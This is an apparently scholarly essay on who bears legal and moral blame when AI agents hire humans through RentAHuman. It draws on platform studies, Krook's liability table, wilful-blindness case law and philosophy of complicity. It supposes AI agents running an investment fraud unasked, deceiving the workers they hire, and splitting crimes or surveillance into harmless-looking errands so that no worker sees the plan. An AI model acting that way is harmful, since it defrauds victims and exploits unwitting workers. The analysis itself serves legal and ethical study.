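RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Most of these people signed up early, since the site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch. But having a profile doesn't guarantee paid work. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing, and Parolari mentions users who received few offers or had trouble getting paid.

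Most of the hirers are also human. In *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, says that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. In one job, a human artist who wanted to try out the site paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job".

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) provides the most recent figures, from 779 tasks collected on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. The hirer was labelled as a human on 676 tasks and as an agent or bot on 72, while the other 31 were unclear. The 72 came from only 20 account names. More than half of the 779 tasks were already marked "cancelled". So few people have probably worked for an AI agent that was acting on its own, although the software and the workforce are in place if agents start hiring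 in large numbers.

### What a worker can see

The most detailed evidence of misuse comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, for which Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 tasks from RentAHuman on 20 February. Software sent 99 of these (32.7%) straight to the site, without anyone filling in a web form. The median price was $25 per worker.

Mehta and Deshkumar found six kinds of abuse: account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, getting round login checks, and referral fraud. They then tested seven simple screening rules, one of which looked for requests to pay or talk outside the platform. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks (17.2%). Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 of those as abuse, but their list of the six kinds adds up to only 35, so the true rate is uncertain. They also wrote the rules after labelling the same tasks, so it is hard to know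 how well the rules would work on new ones.

This was also a convenience sample of the tasks publicly visible at one moment, and more than half of them dated from the site's first few days. Tasks posted programmatically were not necessarily written by an autonomous AI, because a person can easily write a program that posts tasks. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests automation, but a human may still have planned all 20.

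The most important finding for judging the workers is that the site labelled 300 of the 303 posts as coming from a human, including every programmatic one. Workers therefore couldn't tell whether a person or a program was hiring them, let alone why. By May the labels were more varied, but YeckehZaare had no way to verify them. Workers often have to reveal much more about themselves than whoever is hiring them, and about 31 percent of the tasks in the May sample required proof of identity.

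Not knowing who is hiring is a much weaker excuse than not knowing what the work is for. A man who knowingly collects the proceeds of a fraud for someone he believes is a human swindler is still guilty if the swindler turns out to be software. Ana has the stronger excuse, because she doesn't know there is a fraud.

An AI agent can keep workers ignorant of its plan by splitting it up. Krook imagines an agent that divides a terrorist attack into separate errands, such as buying a backpack, hiring storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is legal, and a worker who does only one doesn't know the plan. In an example from JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), somebody tells an agent to find out everything it can about a person's daily routine. One worker notes when the person leaves a building each morning, another photographs an address, and another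 checks which car is parked outside a house at night. Only the agent and whoever instructed it see all the results.

But some of these errands are more suspicious than others. People buy backpacks for many reasons, but there are far fewer good reasons to pay a stranger to record when somebody leaves a building. The real tasks that Mehta and Deshkumar collected vary in the same way. One was to phone a public institution and confirm its opening hours, which is hardly suspicious. Another was to find a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person, and anyone who accepted it should at least have wondered whether that individual wanted to be found.

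Strangeness alone is a poor warning sign on a site like this. Pérez Colomé describes a task in Porto that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes, with no reason given. A post in Barcelona asked for someone to meet a man called David at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Krook quotes the Barcelona post as an example of the site's experimental, jokey style, but both of Mehta and Deshkumar's coders independently marked it as a security concern. A worker with a minute to decide can't be expected to judge such a post better than researchers who study them.

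### Who would be liable

Krook considers five ways a crime organised by an AI agent might come about and asks who would be liable in each. The table summarises the answers, using "operator" for the person Krook calls the user.

| What happens | Operator | AI agent | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent turns to crime unasked | No | No | No | If the worker knew |
| The operator orders a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for negligence | If the worker knew or was wilfully blind |
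| Nobody can identify the operator | No | No | Unlikely | If the worker knew |
| Several operators instruct the agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | If the worker knew or was wilfully blind |
| Many agents divide up the work | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | If the worker knew |

The investment scheme belongs in the top row, where only the worker might be liable. That is a strange result for someone paid $25 to run an errand. It comes partly from looking for intent, since Krook later allows that operators and developers may sometimes be negligent. The table also mentions wilful blindness in only two rows, but there is no obvious reason it should matter less in the others.

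Krook thinks hired workers would usually be immune if an operator planned a robbery and then called it off. But in England, workers who knowingly assisted could still be guilty under the Serious Crime Act 2007.

In every row, an entirely ignorant worker is not liable. Krook calls such a worker an innocent agent, although no guilty human uses Ana to commit the crime in the investment scheme. Krook proposes holding operators and workers liable for what AI agents do, based on intent, recklessness or strict liability, to reduce the number of crimes for which nobody is held responsible.

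### Is strict liability fair to Ana?

Krook would make workers strictly liable for "common knowledge risks", meaning they would be legally responsible for a harm even if they neither intended it nor were careless. This would be a large change, because the English rule Krook cites, from *Johnson v Youden* (1950), requires an accomplice to at least know the essential facts of the offence.

There are good arguments for strict liability in some industries. It encourages people to be vigilant, deters others, and places the risks of a dangerous business on those who run it. Krook draws comparisons with chemical manufacturers and the keepers of dangerous animals. But both know what they are handling, and a chemical company can improve its safety procedures, buy insurance and charge its customers for the cost.

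Ana has none of these advantages. She doesn't know she is dealing with an AI agent, and she can't control what it does next. If a court ordered her to repay the whole $400,000, she would need to do another 16,000 jobs at the median fee of $25.

Strict liability also wouldn't make Ana usefully more vigilant. She could ask what the mailbox was for, and the agent could truthfully answer that it was for business post. She could be sure of avoiding liability only by refusing every errand from a stranger. Honest and cautious people might then leave the site to the desperate, the reckless and people who had never heard of the law.

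Limiting strict liability to common-knowledge risks doesn't solve the problem. It may be common knowledge that some AI agents commit crimes, but that risk applies to every errand an agent might post, so the limit would exclude almost nothing. If the rule instead covers only errands that people know to be risky, such as passing a stranger's money through one's own bank account, a worker who takes one without checking is already careless. The law can punish that carelessness without strict liability, which adds little except the conviction of people who did check.

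A narrower kind of strict liability might be fair. For example, a law could require anyone who rents a mailbox for someone else to verify and record the customer's name, and fine those who don't. Ana could comply with that rule, and if she didn't, she would be fined for skipping the check, not for a fraud she knew nothing about.

The platform is a better candidate for a strict duty than the worker. It holds the money in escrow and can see that the same account has ordered a mailbox, parcel collections and company papers, whereas Ana sees only the mailbox. JURIST raises the concern that nobody at the platform would see enough to notice what an agent was putting together. That may be true now, but Mehta and Deshkumar's rules show that some screening would be cheap. Such screening would catch crude abuse more easily than an innocent-looking request for a mailbox, so compensating the investors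 might still require insurance.

Liability based on recklessness is much more defensible, because it would cover Ben but not Ana. Krook also suggests that courts may come to expect reasonable care from people who work for AI agents, and that someone who accepts a huge transfer of money without any checks would be negligent. A negligence standard would also cover Ben but not Ana.

### Deciding not to ask

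Ben would probably say that he didn't know about the fraud. That's true, but only because he chose not to find out. Krook says this "don't ask questions" approach might be enough for a guilty mind, but doesn't explain why deliberate ignorance should ever count as knowledge.

An American case with facts much like Ben's helps to explain it. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a stranger in Mexico offered Jewell $100 to drive a car across the border. Jewell thought the car probably contained something illegal. He looked in the glove box, under the seat and in the trunk, but not in a secret compartment, which held 110 pounds of marijuana. He said he knew about the compartment but not about the drugs. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction for *knowingly* bringing them into the country.

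The practical reason for treating the driver as though he knew is that if ignorance always excused people, smugglers could protect their drivers by telling them to leave the compartment shut. The moral reason is that a driver who thinks there are probably drugs in the car, and avoids looking so that he can deny it later, seems about as much to blame as one who looks and drives on, since both are willing to carry drugs.

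The wilful blindness rule needs limits, or it would treat every careless person as if they knew the truth. The US Supreme Court set two requirements in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law. The person must believe there is a high probability that a fact is true, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Someone who should have been suspicious but wasn't, or who saw a modest risk and ignored it, isn't wilfully blind.

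Ben has the belief this standard requires if he thought the parcels were probably connected with a fraud. If he only found triple pay a bit odd, and put the chance of a crime at one in ten, he was at most reckless. Whether keeping quiet counts as a deliberate step is also debatable. The driver in *Jewell* only left a compartment alone, but his case is decades older than the Supreme Court's test. Ben's defence would be weaker if he had told the agent not to explain what the parcels were for.

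Even if Ben is wilfully blind, he may be less to blame than Chloe, who knows about the fraud and helps anyway. That depends on what he would have done if he had opened a parcel and found an investor's savings and a hopeful letter. If he would have gone straight to the police, he avoided the truth because it would have stopped him, which is cowardly but shows that he cared somewhat about the victims. If he would have resealed the parcel and carried on, he is as bad as Chloe, and his ignorance was only a precaution. A court can rarely know which is true. That is a good reason for the law to have a single rule, but it doesn't show that all wilfully blind people are equally to blame.

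### Comparing Ana and Ben

Ana didn't know about the fraud and had no reason to look further, given the errand, so she isn't to blame, even if the scheme depended on her mailbox. Lepora and Goodin's formula gives the same result.

But if the agent had told Ana to put a false name on the rental form and never mention the arrangement to anyone, she would have had good reason to ask why. Secrecy is usually a better warning sign than oddness, because people who want something strange but harmless seldom mind who knows about it. One real post in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample offered $60 an hour to someone who would pose as another person in job interviews and daily work, and it required discretion. A worker who took that job could hardly claim not to know that it involved deception.

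Ben's warning sign was the triple pay for sealed parcels, and he did become suspicious. High pay can have innocent explanations, such as urgency or an AI agent misjudging the going rate, but triple pay for sealed parcels is harder to explain. It would have taken Ben little effort to ask what was in them, search online for the name on the labels or turn the job down. The agent might have lied, but even an evasive answer would have been informative. Since Ben never asked, he can't fairly use the possibility of a lie as an excuse.

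Ben was also closer to the harm. If the parcels contained the investors' cash, he was handling stolen money when there were few chances left to stop it from disappearing. An unsuspecting courier who carried the same parcels would be no more to blame than Ana. But when someone already suspects wrongdoing, being this close to the harm makes it more serious not to ask. Ben could also have reconsidered at each new collection, whereas Ana rented the mailbox once.

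Financial need is the hardest factor to weigh. Nobody threatened Ben, so he has no defence of duress, but poverty can make a job difficult to refuse. JURIST points out that sites like RentAHuman could be an extraordinary opportunity for people with few other ways to earn foreign income. If Ben needed the money for rent, he deserves less blame than a well-paid man who collected the parcels for spending money. He is still to blame, though, because he was mainly risking other people's savings, and some of the investors may have been as poor as he was.

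Need is also a better excuse for Ben's accepting the job than for his not asking about it, unless he would have lost the work by asking. That is quite possible, since the tasks in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample attracted a median of 29 applications each, and a hirer could easily replace a worker who asked awkward questions. Ben might add that if he had refused, another applicant would have collected the parcels anyway.

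## Does it matter that someone else would have done the job?

Ben's excuse combines three claims: if he had turned the job down, another applicant would have taken it; the investors would then have lost just as much; and it isn't wrong to do something that leaves nobody worse off than they would have been anyway. The first two are factual claims, and either could be false. The third is a moral claim that few people who rely on it would accept in every case. As Glover (1975) points out in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, someone will always take a job as a hired killer or a torturer.

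People use the excuse in two situations. In the first, the helper is replaceable. Ben is replaceable because many people may be willing to do his one task, but only he collects the parcels, and the other applicants do nothing. In the second, the harm is overdetermined, which means that more people contribute than are needed to cause it. If the agent hired five people to register companies but needed only one company, all five would have helped, and any of them could say that the other four were enough.

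When several people each give enough help to bring about a harm, it is doubtful whether any one of them caused it. There is less doubt about Ben, since nobody else moved the parcels. On the counterfactual theory of causation, he might not have caused the harm, because it would have happened without him. But by the same reasoning, a hitman doesn't cause a death if a colleague would otherwise have killed the victim. Gardner would count Ben's help because the agent used it, and Kutz doesn't require help to make a difference. So Ben has a more promising excuse if he argues that refusing would have been pointless than if he denies contributing to the harm.

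### Twenty-nine applicants

Tasks in the RentAHuman study attracted a median of 29 applications each, so suppose Ben has 28 rivals. Let q be the probability that any one of them would do the job, and suppose for now that they decide independently. Ben's refusal stops the task only if all 28 would refuse too:

$$P(\text{task stopped}) = (1-q)^{28}$$

If q is 0.05, the chance that nobody else would have done the job is about 0.24, so Ben is wrong to be sure that someone would have. If q is 0.2, the chance is about 0.002, and he is almost certainly right. He can't know which value of q is closer to the truth, and a modest mistake about how scrupulous strangers are changes the result more than a hundredfold.

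The rivals may not decide independently either, since they all see the same advertisement. Suppose the job is equally likely to look innocent or criminal to them, and each would take it with probability 0.39 if it looks innocent and 0.01 if it looks criminal. Each rival's average probability of taking the job is still 0.2, but the chance that Ben's refusal stops the task rises from 0.002 to about 0.38. Ben also has some evidence that the job looks criminal to the rivals, because it looked suspicious to him.

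His own behaviour is also evidence that someone else would have done the job. He suspected a crime and took the job anyway, so if the others are like him, they would have done the same. The excuse is therefore most accurate where many people are prepared to use it, and this counts against accepting it.

These figures are only a rough guide. The agent could advertise again if everyone refused, which would make refusal less effective. But a delay might give an investor time to cancel a payment, so refusing could do some good even if somebody else eventually collected the parcels.

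### When making no difference excuses

Glover approaches the excuse as a consequentialist, judging acts by their consequences. He accepts that an act isn't wrong if it makes no difference once we count all its effects, but he thinks people often overlook some of them. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because another scientist would otherwise take it.

If the scientist refuses, he can look for more useful work, which the other candidate might not have done. His refusal may also make such research less respectable among his colleagues, and it leaves him free to campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Small effects can also grow through what Glover calls a spiral, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

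He admits that these considerations don't always apply. The scientist might have no influence, a large family to feed and no prospect of another job. Ben may be in a similar position. If he quietly declines a task on a website, nobody knows, so he sets no example.

Glover has a separate answer for harms made up of many small contributions. In his example, 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They begin to feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but all 100 still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

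This "principle of divisibility" would apply to an AI agent that stole one cent from each of 40 million people, which also comes to $400,000. It doesn't help much with Ben's errand, because someone either collects a parcel or doesn't. Dividing the harm can also give the wrong answer when more people help than are needed. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, borrows a case in which five people save 25 lives although four would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person could justify joining the other four instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die, when he should obviously save that person.

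Many people will object that Glover lets too much depend on how many other wrongdoers are available. They may prefer Solzhenitsyn's principle of not letting evil come through oneself. Glover thinks this principle can put a person's own moral purity ahead of other people's lives. He suggests that we are drawn to it because we admire people who live by it and confuse judging a person with judging an act.

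That distinction weakens Ben's excuse. Whether Ben is to blame is a question about Ben, and his willingness to help with a probable fraud for triple pay is no more admirable because other people would also have taken the job.

### Harming people together

If two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, neither man made a difference to whether he died. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, so overdetermined harms like this one are a puzzle for anyone who judges an act only by what it changes. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, answers that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

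Parfit limits the group to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without this limit, the group could include Fred Astaire, who had nothing to do with the killing, because the victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Astaire had acted differently.

Parfit's appeal to the smallest group works for the gunmen, but he gives a case where it doesn't. Four people standing on a platform would be enough to save a hundred trapped miners, and five stand on it. The miners would have died if any two of the five had stayed away. There are ten such pairs, so there is no single smallest group, although all five together seem to have saved the miners. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objects more broadly that Parfit assumes there is an easy way to get from the total effects of many acts to responsibility for one of them.

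Parfit's rule works for the five people who registered companies, since preventing the harm would have required all five to refuse, but it doesn't fit Ben's case. To find a group whose members could have saved the investors by acting differently, we may have to include the applicants who would have replaced him. Those applicants did nothing, and it is hard to believe that they harmed the investors merely by being willing to take the job.

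In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, Parfit withdrew the claim that we need to consider what people do together. He now thought it was enough to ask what each person should do given the evidence. Suppose ten miners are equally likely to be in either of two flooding shafts. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in one shaft, closing the second saves all ten if they are in the other, and closing the third saves nine wherever they are. We should close the third gate, even though we know that one of the other gates would save all ten. In the same way, a gunman who doesn't know whether the other man will miss can't excuse himself afterwards by pointing out that the other man hit.

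### What refusing is worth

Kagan relies on the same idea. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers make no difference to how many chickens suffer. But a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference to 25 chickens, so on average the purchase causes one chicken to suffer. If that suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating the chicken, the customer shouldn't buy it.

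The same reasoning gives the expected value of Ben's refusal. The table shows how much it would save the investors on average, first if the task moves $10,000 and then if the whole fraud depends on the task.

| How the other 28 decide | Chance that refusal stops the task | If $10,000 is at stake | If $400,000 is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, q = 0.05 | 0.24 | $2,400 | $95,000 |
| Independently, q = 0.2 | 0.002 | $19 | $770 |
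| Alike, with the same average of 0.2 | 0.38 | $3,800 | $151,000 |

If Ben earns $75 for the errand, the investors' expected loss is greater than his gain in five of the six cases. So "someone else would probably have done it" is usually a bad excuse, even if only consequences matter.

But in the remaining case, refusing costs Ben $75 and saves the investors $19. Kagan accepts the general implication. If a reliable informant tells a customer that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day, one more purchase can't trigger an order, so a consequentialist has no objection to it unless it encourages other people to eat chicken.

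Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks that real customers are often in nearly that position. His example is a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. One more customer has almost no chance of pushing sales past that threshold. Budolfson argues that real supply chains also contain waste and slack, which absorb the effect of a single purchase. Norcross replies that such complications don't defeat the argument from expected effects. Their dispute is partly about markets, but Ben's situation is simpler, because 28 willing applicants would clearly absorb the effect of his choice.

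The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) defends the consequentialist verdict on the grounds that if everyone else is certain to cause a harm whatever I do, my trying to cooperate in avoiding it achieves nothing, and the fault lies with the others. This is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to make a pointless sacrifice, but it is less convincing as a defence of someone who joins in. Budolfson himself sets aside cases like a group assault, in which each attacker violates the victim's rights whether or not he makes a difference. Carrying off people's savings seems closer to joining an assault than to buying a chicken.

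### Helping without making a difference

In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that an act can play a real part in bringing about an outcome even if it won't change that outcome. Her example is a voter who sees her vote as progress towards electing Hillary Clinton, though she doesn't think it will decide the election.

In one of Parfit's cases, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which will take it to a thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice, but it seems strange to say that none of the people who poured water helped.

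Nefsky needs to distinguish this from pouring water into a cart that is already full. Her test is whether, when someone acts, the outcome might still fail to happen at least partly because too few people act that way. If so, another such act isn't superfluous. Ben passes this test as long as the parcels might go uncollected for lack of a willing courier, so he helps the fraud even if it turns out that someone would have replaced him.

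This fits the way people ordinarily talk about helping, but it isn't obvious why helping should matter if it changes nothing. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, argues that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that even if people have a reason to act when they can't make a difference, it can't be the one Nefsky gives. Nefsky's test also requires only that failure be possible. A one-in-a-million chance that nobody else will come forward satisfies it as well as an even chance does, although an even chance surely gives Ben a much stronger reason to refuse.

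Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, goes further and drops the need for any causal contribution. He widens Kutz's principle so that people are to blame for a collective harm if they knowingly participate in it. This covers Chloe, who knows about the fraud but needn't intend it to succeed. On this view, it wouldn't matter whether someone else would have done the job or whether the agent ever used her papers.

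However, Lawson's view is only as clear as the idea of participating. In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Katz (2023) imagines a Nazi who posts propaganda online to help a group of other Nazis. The group despises him, and his posts have no effect because everyone ignores them. Katz thinks he has tried and failed to be complicit. If an act that could never affect a wrong still counts as taking part in it, it is hard to say what wouldn't count. Chloe is a better candidate for complicity than the Nazi because her papers could have been useful, but that explanation relies on causation again.

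### Buying a dress made by slaves

Philosophers have analyzed the problem of tiny contributions most fully in the case of shoppers. In Katz's main example, Carla wants to buy a dress from a large chain, Big Box, and discovers that child slaves made it. Big Box sells a million of these dresses a year and would stop stocking them only if sales fell below 10,000. Her purchase would make no difference, but many people feel it would make her complicit.

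If they are wrong, the consequences are odd. Katz compares Carla with Aisha, who is thinking of buying a similar dress from Bob, a small trader who owns the slaves himself and might notice a lost sale. Aisha could then avoid complicity with slavery by buying her slave-made dress from Big Box instead.

Some philosophers say that Carla joins in something the company or its other customers are doing. Katz doubts this, because Carla wants a dress and isn't trying to help the company profit or other shoppers create demand. He argues instead that she contributes causally. Suppose a motion needs three votes and gets four. No single vote is necessary, but each is part of what passes the motion. Similarly, if 10,000 strangers each hit a man with a rock at the same moment, and ten rocks would have been enough to kill him, it would be strange to say that none of the strangers helped cause his death.

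Carla's contribution is minute, however, and Katz follows Lepora and Goodin in discounting the wrong accordingly, so her share of the blame may be small even though slavery is terrible. He thinks Carla shouldn't buy the dress if an ethical one costs the same. If the ethical dress costs three times as much and she is buying for her daughter on a tight budget, buying the unethical one may be permissible. If she can easily afford the ethical dress, he leans towards thinking she should buy it, though he admits that even a modest personal cost might outweigh so small a contribution.

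Katz adds reasons that don't depend on the size of the contribution. Buying the dress may conflict with Carla's own values and make her more indifferent to wrongdoing. It may also show disregard for the slaves, even if they never find out. He doesn't think such disregard is clearly wrong by itself. One purchase also may not show much about someone who campaigns against sweatshops.

Ben has a weaker defence than Carla. She is one of a million customers paying for something a company has already made, and her contribution is small because so many others also contribute. Ben carries the parcels alone. The people who would have taken the job in his place contribute nothing, so they don't reduce his share as the other customers reduce hers.

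Lepora and Goodin's formula can obscure this difference. If q is 0.2, the "centrality" of Ben's help, or the chance that it is necessary, is only 0.002, and a hitman with enough competitors would score just as low. Their other measures, such as how close the helper is to the harm, have to make up for this. Centrality is a poor measure of how much blame someone deserves for agreeing to help, though it may be a good measure of what refusing would achieve.

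### An employer that doesn't need anyone in particular

A human swindler can also replace Ben, but it takes him time, and everyone he approaches might recognise him later. An AI agent can repost the job immediately with little effort, and it has no face to recognise. It can also deliberately ensure that nobody it hires is pivotal. It could hire three couriers for every errand, or divide the work so finely that no single piece would be essential.

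This shouldn't reduce anyone's blame, because a helper's innocence can't depend on how thoroughly the wrongdoer has prepared for refusals. Budolfson describes factory farmers who breed and waste extra animals so that no single purchase can make a difference. If making no difference were a full excuse, the farmers could make it permissible to buy their meat by treating even more animals cruelly. By the same reasoning, an AI agent could excuse all its couriers by hiring a few more than it needed.

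Sometimes the AI agent could have done the accomplice's job itself. It could probably have improved its investor statements without Dev, so his suggestions may have saved it very little work. But he offered them because he wanted the fraud to succeed, so he deserves little credit if they helped less than he hoped.

The availability of a replacement does affect how much good a refusal can do. Parfit argued in 1984 that people should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better and, if they can, persuade it to act. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, similarly argues that people are obliged to contribute to a joint effort only if it is likely enough to succeed and they can make success sufficiently more likely. Ben can't easily organise the other applicants because he doesn't know who they are, but he could post a public warning. If the warning cut q from 0.2 to 0.05,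 the chance that his refusal would stop the task would rise from 0.002 to 0.24.

Reporting the job is probably more useful than refusing it, because one report can be enough, whereas refusing stops the task only if all 29 applicants do it. If each applicant had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting the job, the chance of at least one report would be 77 percent. A report might not stop the fraud, but the platform or the police could look into it.

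Ben might now say that someone else will report the job. This is the same excuse, and it is often less plausible here. If each of the others has only a 1 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 75 percent chance that none of them will.

Ben would still have to refuse the job as well as report it, unless he told the police first and they asked him to collect the parcels and hand them over. In that case, the fact that another courier would have delivered the parcels to the agent would be a good reason to take the job. Glover warns that a life of constant pretence may corrupt a scientist who takes the weapons job in order to work as slowly as possible, but a single errand carries less of that danger.

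## What do unwitting helpers owe?

Unlike Ben, who suspected something and so could have reported the job, Ana had no suspicions when she rented the mailbox. Suppose a police officer phones her two months later and explains that a fake investment firm has been using the mailbox as its address.

Ana is not to blame. But if she says "I didn't know", hangs up and never thinks about it again, most people would find her response lacking. It is hard to say why, since what she said was true.

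### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a starker case in 1976, in which a lorry driver, driving carefully, hits and kills a child who runs into the road. Anyone who hears about the accident can feel ordinary regret, wishing it hadn't happened. Remorse would imply that the driver was at fault. Williams thought the driver would feel something different from both, which he called agent-regret, the regret people feel for harm they caused without fault.

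Agent-regret includes a wish to make amends in person. Sussman (2014) explains in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* that Williams thought a payment to the parents from a common insurance fund could not replace the driver's own efforts. Sussman compares the driver to a professor who has insulted a student and still needs to apologise even if the head of department issues a statement.

Other people's reactions to agent-regret are inconsistent. *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* describes Nick, who has broken some vases by bad luck. If he feels responsible, we tell him that he shouldn't, but if he feels nothing in particular, we think less of him, even though he is reacting as we would have advised. Ana's friends would probably treat her the same way.

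### Rational or only natural?

Agent-regret may be a mistake that decent people tend to make, and Sussman considers several explanations of this kind. The driver is a biased judge of his own driving, so he should take seriously the possibility that he was at fault until someone more impartial clears him. Withholding an apology one owes is also worse than offering one nobody needed. On this view, agent-regret is a cautious form of remorse.

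That might explain Ana's first few days, when she rereads the agent's messages and looks for a warning she missed. It doesn't explain why she might still feel bad after finding none. Wojtowicz argues in *The Purity of Agent-Regret* that the feeling doesn't depend on any suspicion of fault. The lorry driver can be sure he drove safely and still feel differently from a bystander.

Wojtowicz also distinguishes regretting an outcome from regretting one's own part in it. A rifleman in a firing squad may believe that the convict deserves to die but wish that he hadn't taken part in killing him. Firing squads often load one rifle with a blank, so that each member can hope that he didn't fire a fatal shot. The practice would make little sense if they could regret only the execution itself.

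The distinction helps with Ana because she was probably as replaceable as Ben. She can know that the investors would have lost the same money without her and still regret that the mailbox was hers.

Sussman thinks agent-regret is rational, for a different reason. Bad luck can make people enemies even when nobody is at fault. The lorry threatens the child's life, so if she had a rocket launcher, she might be entitled to fire it at the innocent driver. Once the danger is over, the two sides need a way to acknowledge that they are back on normal terms.

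There is no special ritual for this, so people borrow the ritual of apology. The driver asks for forgiveness, and so acknowledges that the family was entitled to treat him as a threat. The parents tell him that there is nothing to forgive. Sussman compares the driver's request to offering to pay for an expensive dinner with his much richer father, who always insists on paying. The offer is sincere, because he would pay if his father let him. If the parents never respond, the driver may eventually stop waiting and exonerate himself.

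This explains well why the driver should approach the parents, and why he can apologise without confessing to anything. It explains the feeling itself less convincingly, because if the child had no living relatives, the driver would have nobody to be reconciled with but would presumably feel just as bad.

### Harm through someone else's act

It isn't obvious that agent-regret extends to Ana. The lorry driver hit the child himself, whereas Ana only rented a mailbox and the AI agent deceived the investors. But Sussman allows that someone can become a blameless enemy by facilitating a threat that comes from elsewhere. A person who knew about the fraud could justifiably have snatched the rental form out of Ana's hands, even though she was innocent. On Sussman's account, she owes the investors some amends, though much less than the driver owes the parents.

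The same could be said of the clerk who gave Ana the key. Ana's connection to the scheme is closer, because she rented this mailbox for it at the agent's request, while the clerk rents mailboxes to anyone who asks. But the difference is one of degree, and the clerk might reasonably feel a little agent-regret too.

In *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, Story (2020) uses the term "interpersonal moral luck" for cases in which someone else's actions affect a person's moral standing in a way she can't control. In one example, Robin leaves a getaway car near a bank and goes to the countryside, where nobody can reach her. She shares responsibility for the robbery if the others go through with it, but if they lose their nerve, there is no robbery for her to be responsible for, even though she has done the same thing. In another example, Marianne takes Willoughby, who she knows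 is a scoundrel, to a friend's party, and he steals some electronics. Story thinks Marianne is more to blame than she would be if Willoughby had behaved himself.

But Robin and Marianne were both at fault before anyone else acted. Ana wasn't, so she had no blame that bad luck could increase. Story does suggest that someone who obeys a malicious command may share responsibility for the result even if the malice was hidden. But it is hard to accept that Ana would be to blame for the fraud just because she did what the agent asked. Her position is still unpleasant, because the agent used her work for a purpose she would have rejected.

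Story's other idea, normative entanglement, fits Ana better. People often have a special claim to good behavior from someone whose conduct can damage their moral standing. Marianne can demand more forcefully than most of the other guests that Willoughby put the electronics back. By the same reasoning, a human swindler who tricked Ana into helping would wrong her as well as the investors, and would owe her an apology.

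It is less clear that an AI agent can wrong Ana in this way, because interpersonal moral luck has to come from actions that are open to moral evaluation. If the agent can't do wrong, Ana's bad luck is more like the lorry driver's, and she has no claim against the agent. She may still have a claim against the operator if the operator's carelessness got her involved.

### Moral taint

Ana's discomfort may also be explained by moral taint, a stain that a person gets from being connected to a wrong without being to blame for it. In *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Mellema distinguishes accomplices who bear responsibility for the outcome of a wrong from accomplices who are only tainted by the principal's wrong. Ana is blameless, so she isn't an accomplice in his sense, and if she is tainted, it must be in a broader sense than his.

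*Feeling Responsible* (2024) gives an example of taint without contribution. Martha, a high school student, learns that her late grandfather was an engineer on the project that built the first atomic bombs. She isn't to blame for bombings that happened before she was born, but the connection disturbs her.

Philosophers disagree about what this kind of taint is. According to the article, Anthony Appiah thinks that taint affects a person's public moral integrity and that removing it is a symbolic act, not an obligation. Marina Oshana thinks taint can matter even when nobody else's opinion does, because it concerns whether a person's view of herself is authentic. She considers shame the right response. Larry May emphasises what people do about their associations, and thinks they can be responsible for how they respond when someone they are connected with does wrong.

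A sceptic could object that taint is either blame under another name or mere superstition. If we should think less of Martha because of what her grandfather did, we are blaming her for it. If we shouldn't, the taint seems no more real than a curse on a house where someone was murdered. This is a good objection to the idea that wrongdoing contaminates people by contact, but it is less effective against the more modest idea that a connection with a wrong can give someone a reason to make clear what she thinks of it.

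*Feeling Responsible* describes Martha's reaction as a kind of regret rather than guilt or shame, partly because those words suggest fault and make people defensive. It also warns that the feeling is not a reliable sign of a duty to repair anything.

Taint fits Martha better than Ana, because Martha has a lasting tie to her grandfather, even though she did nothing herself. Ana ran one paid errand for the agent and has no other tie to it, and agent-regret explains her reaction without any appeal to taint. If her neighbours avoid her after reading about the fraud, they are treating her as guilty, even if they call it something else.

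### What Ana should do

Feeling bad doesn't by itself show that Ana owes anybody anything. In *Responsibility and Fault* (2002), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré offers a possible basis for such duties. He argues that intervening in the world is enough to make someone responsible for what results, because acting means taking on certain risks. He calls this outcome responsibility. Whether the person is also to blame or legally liable is a secondary question.

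Outcome responsibility covers many people, including the company that owns the mailbox. It may explain why Ana has some reason to respond, but it doesn't determine how much she owes.

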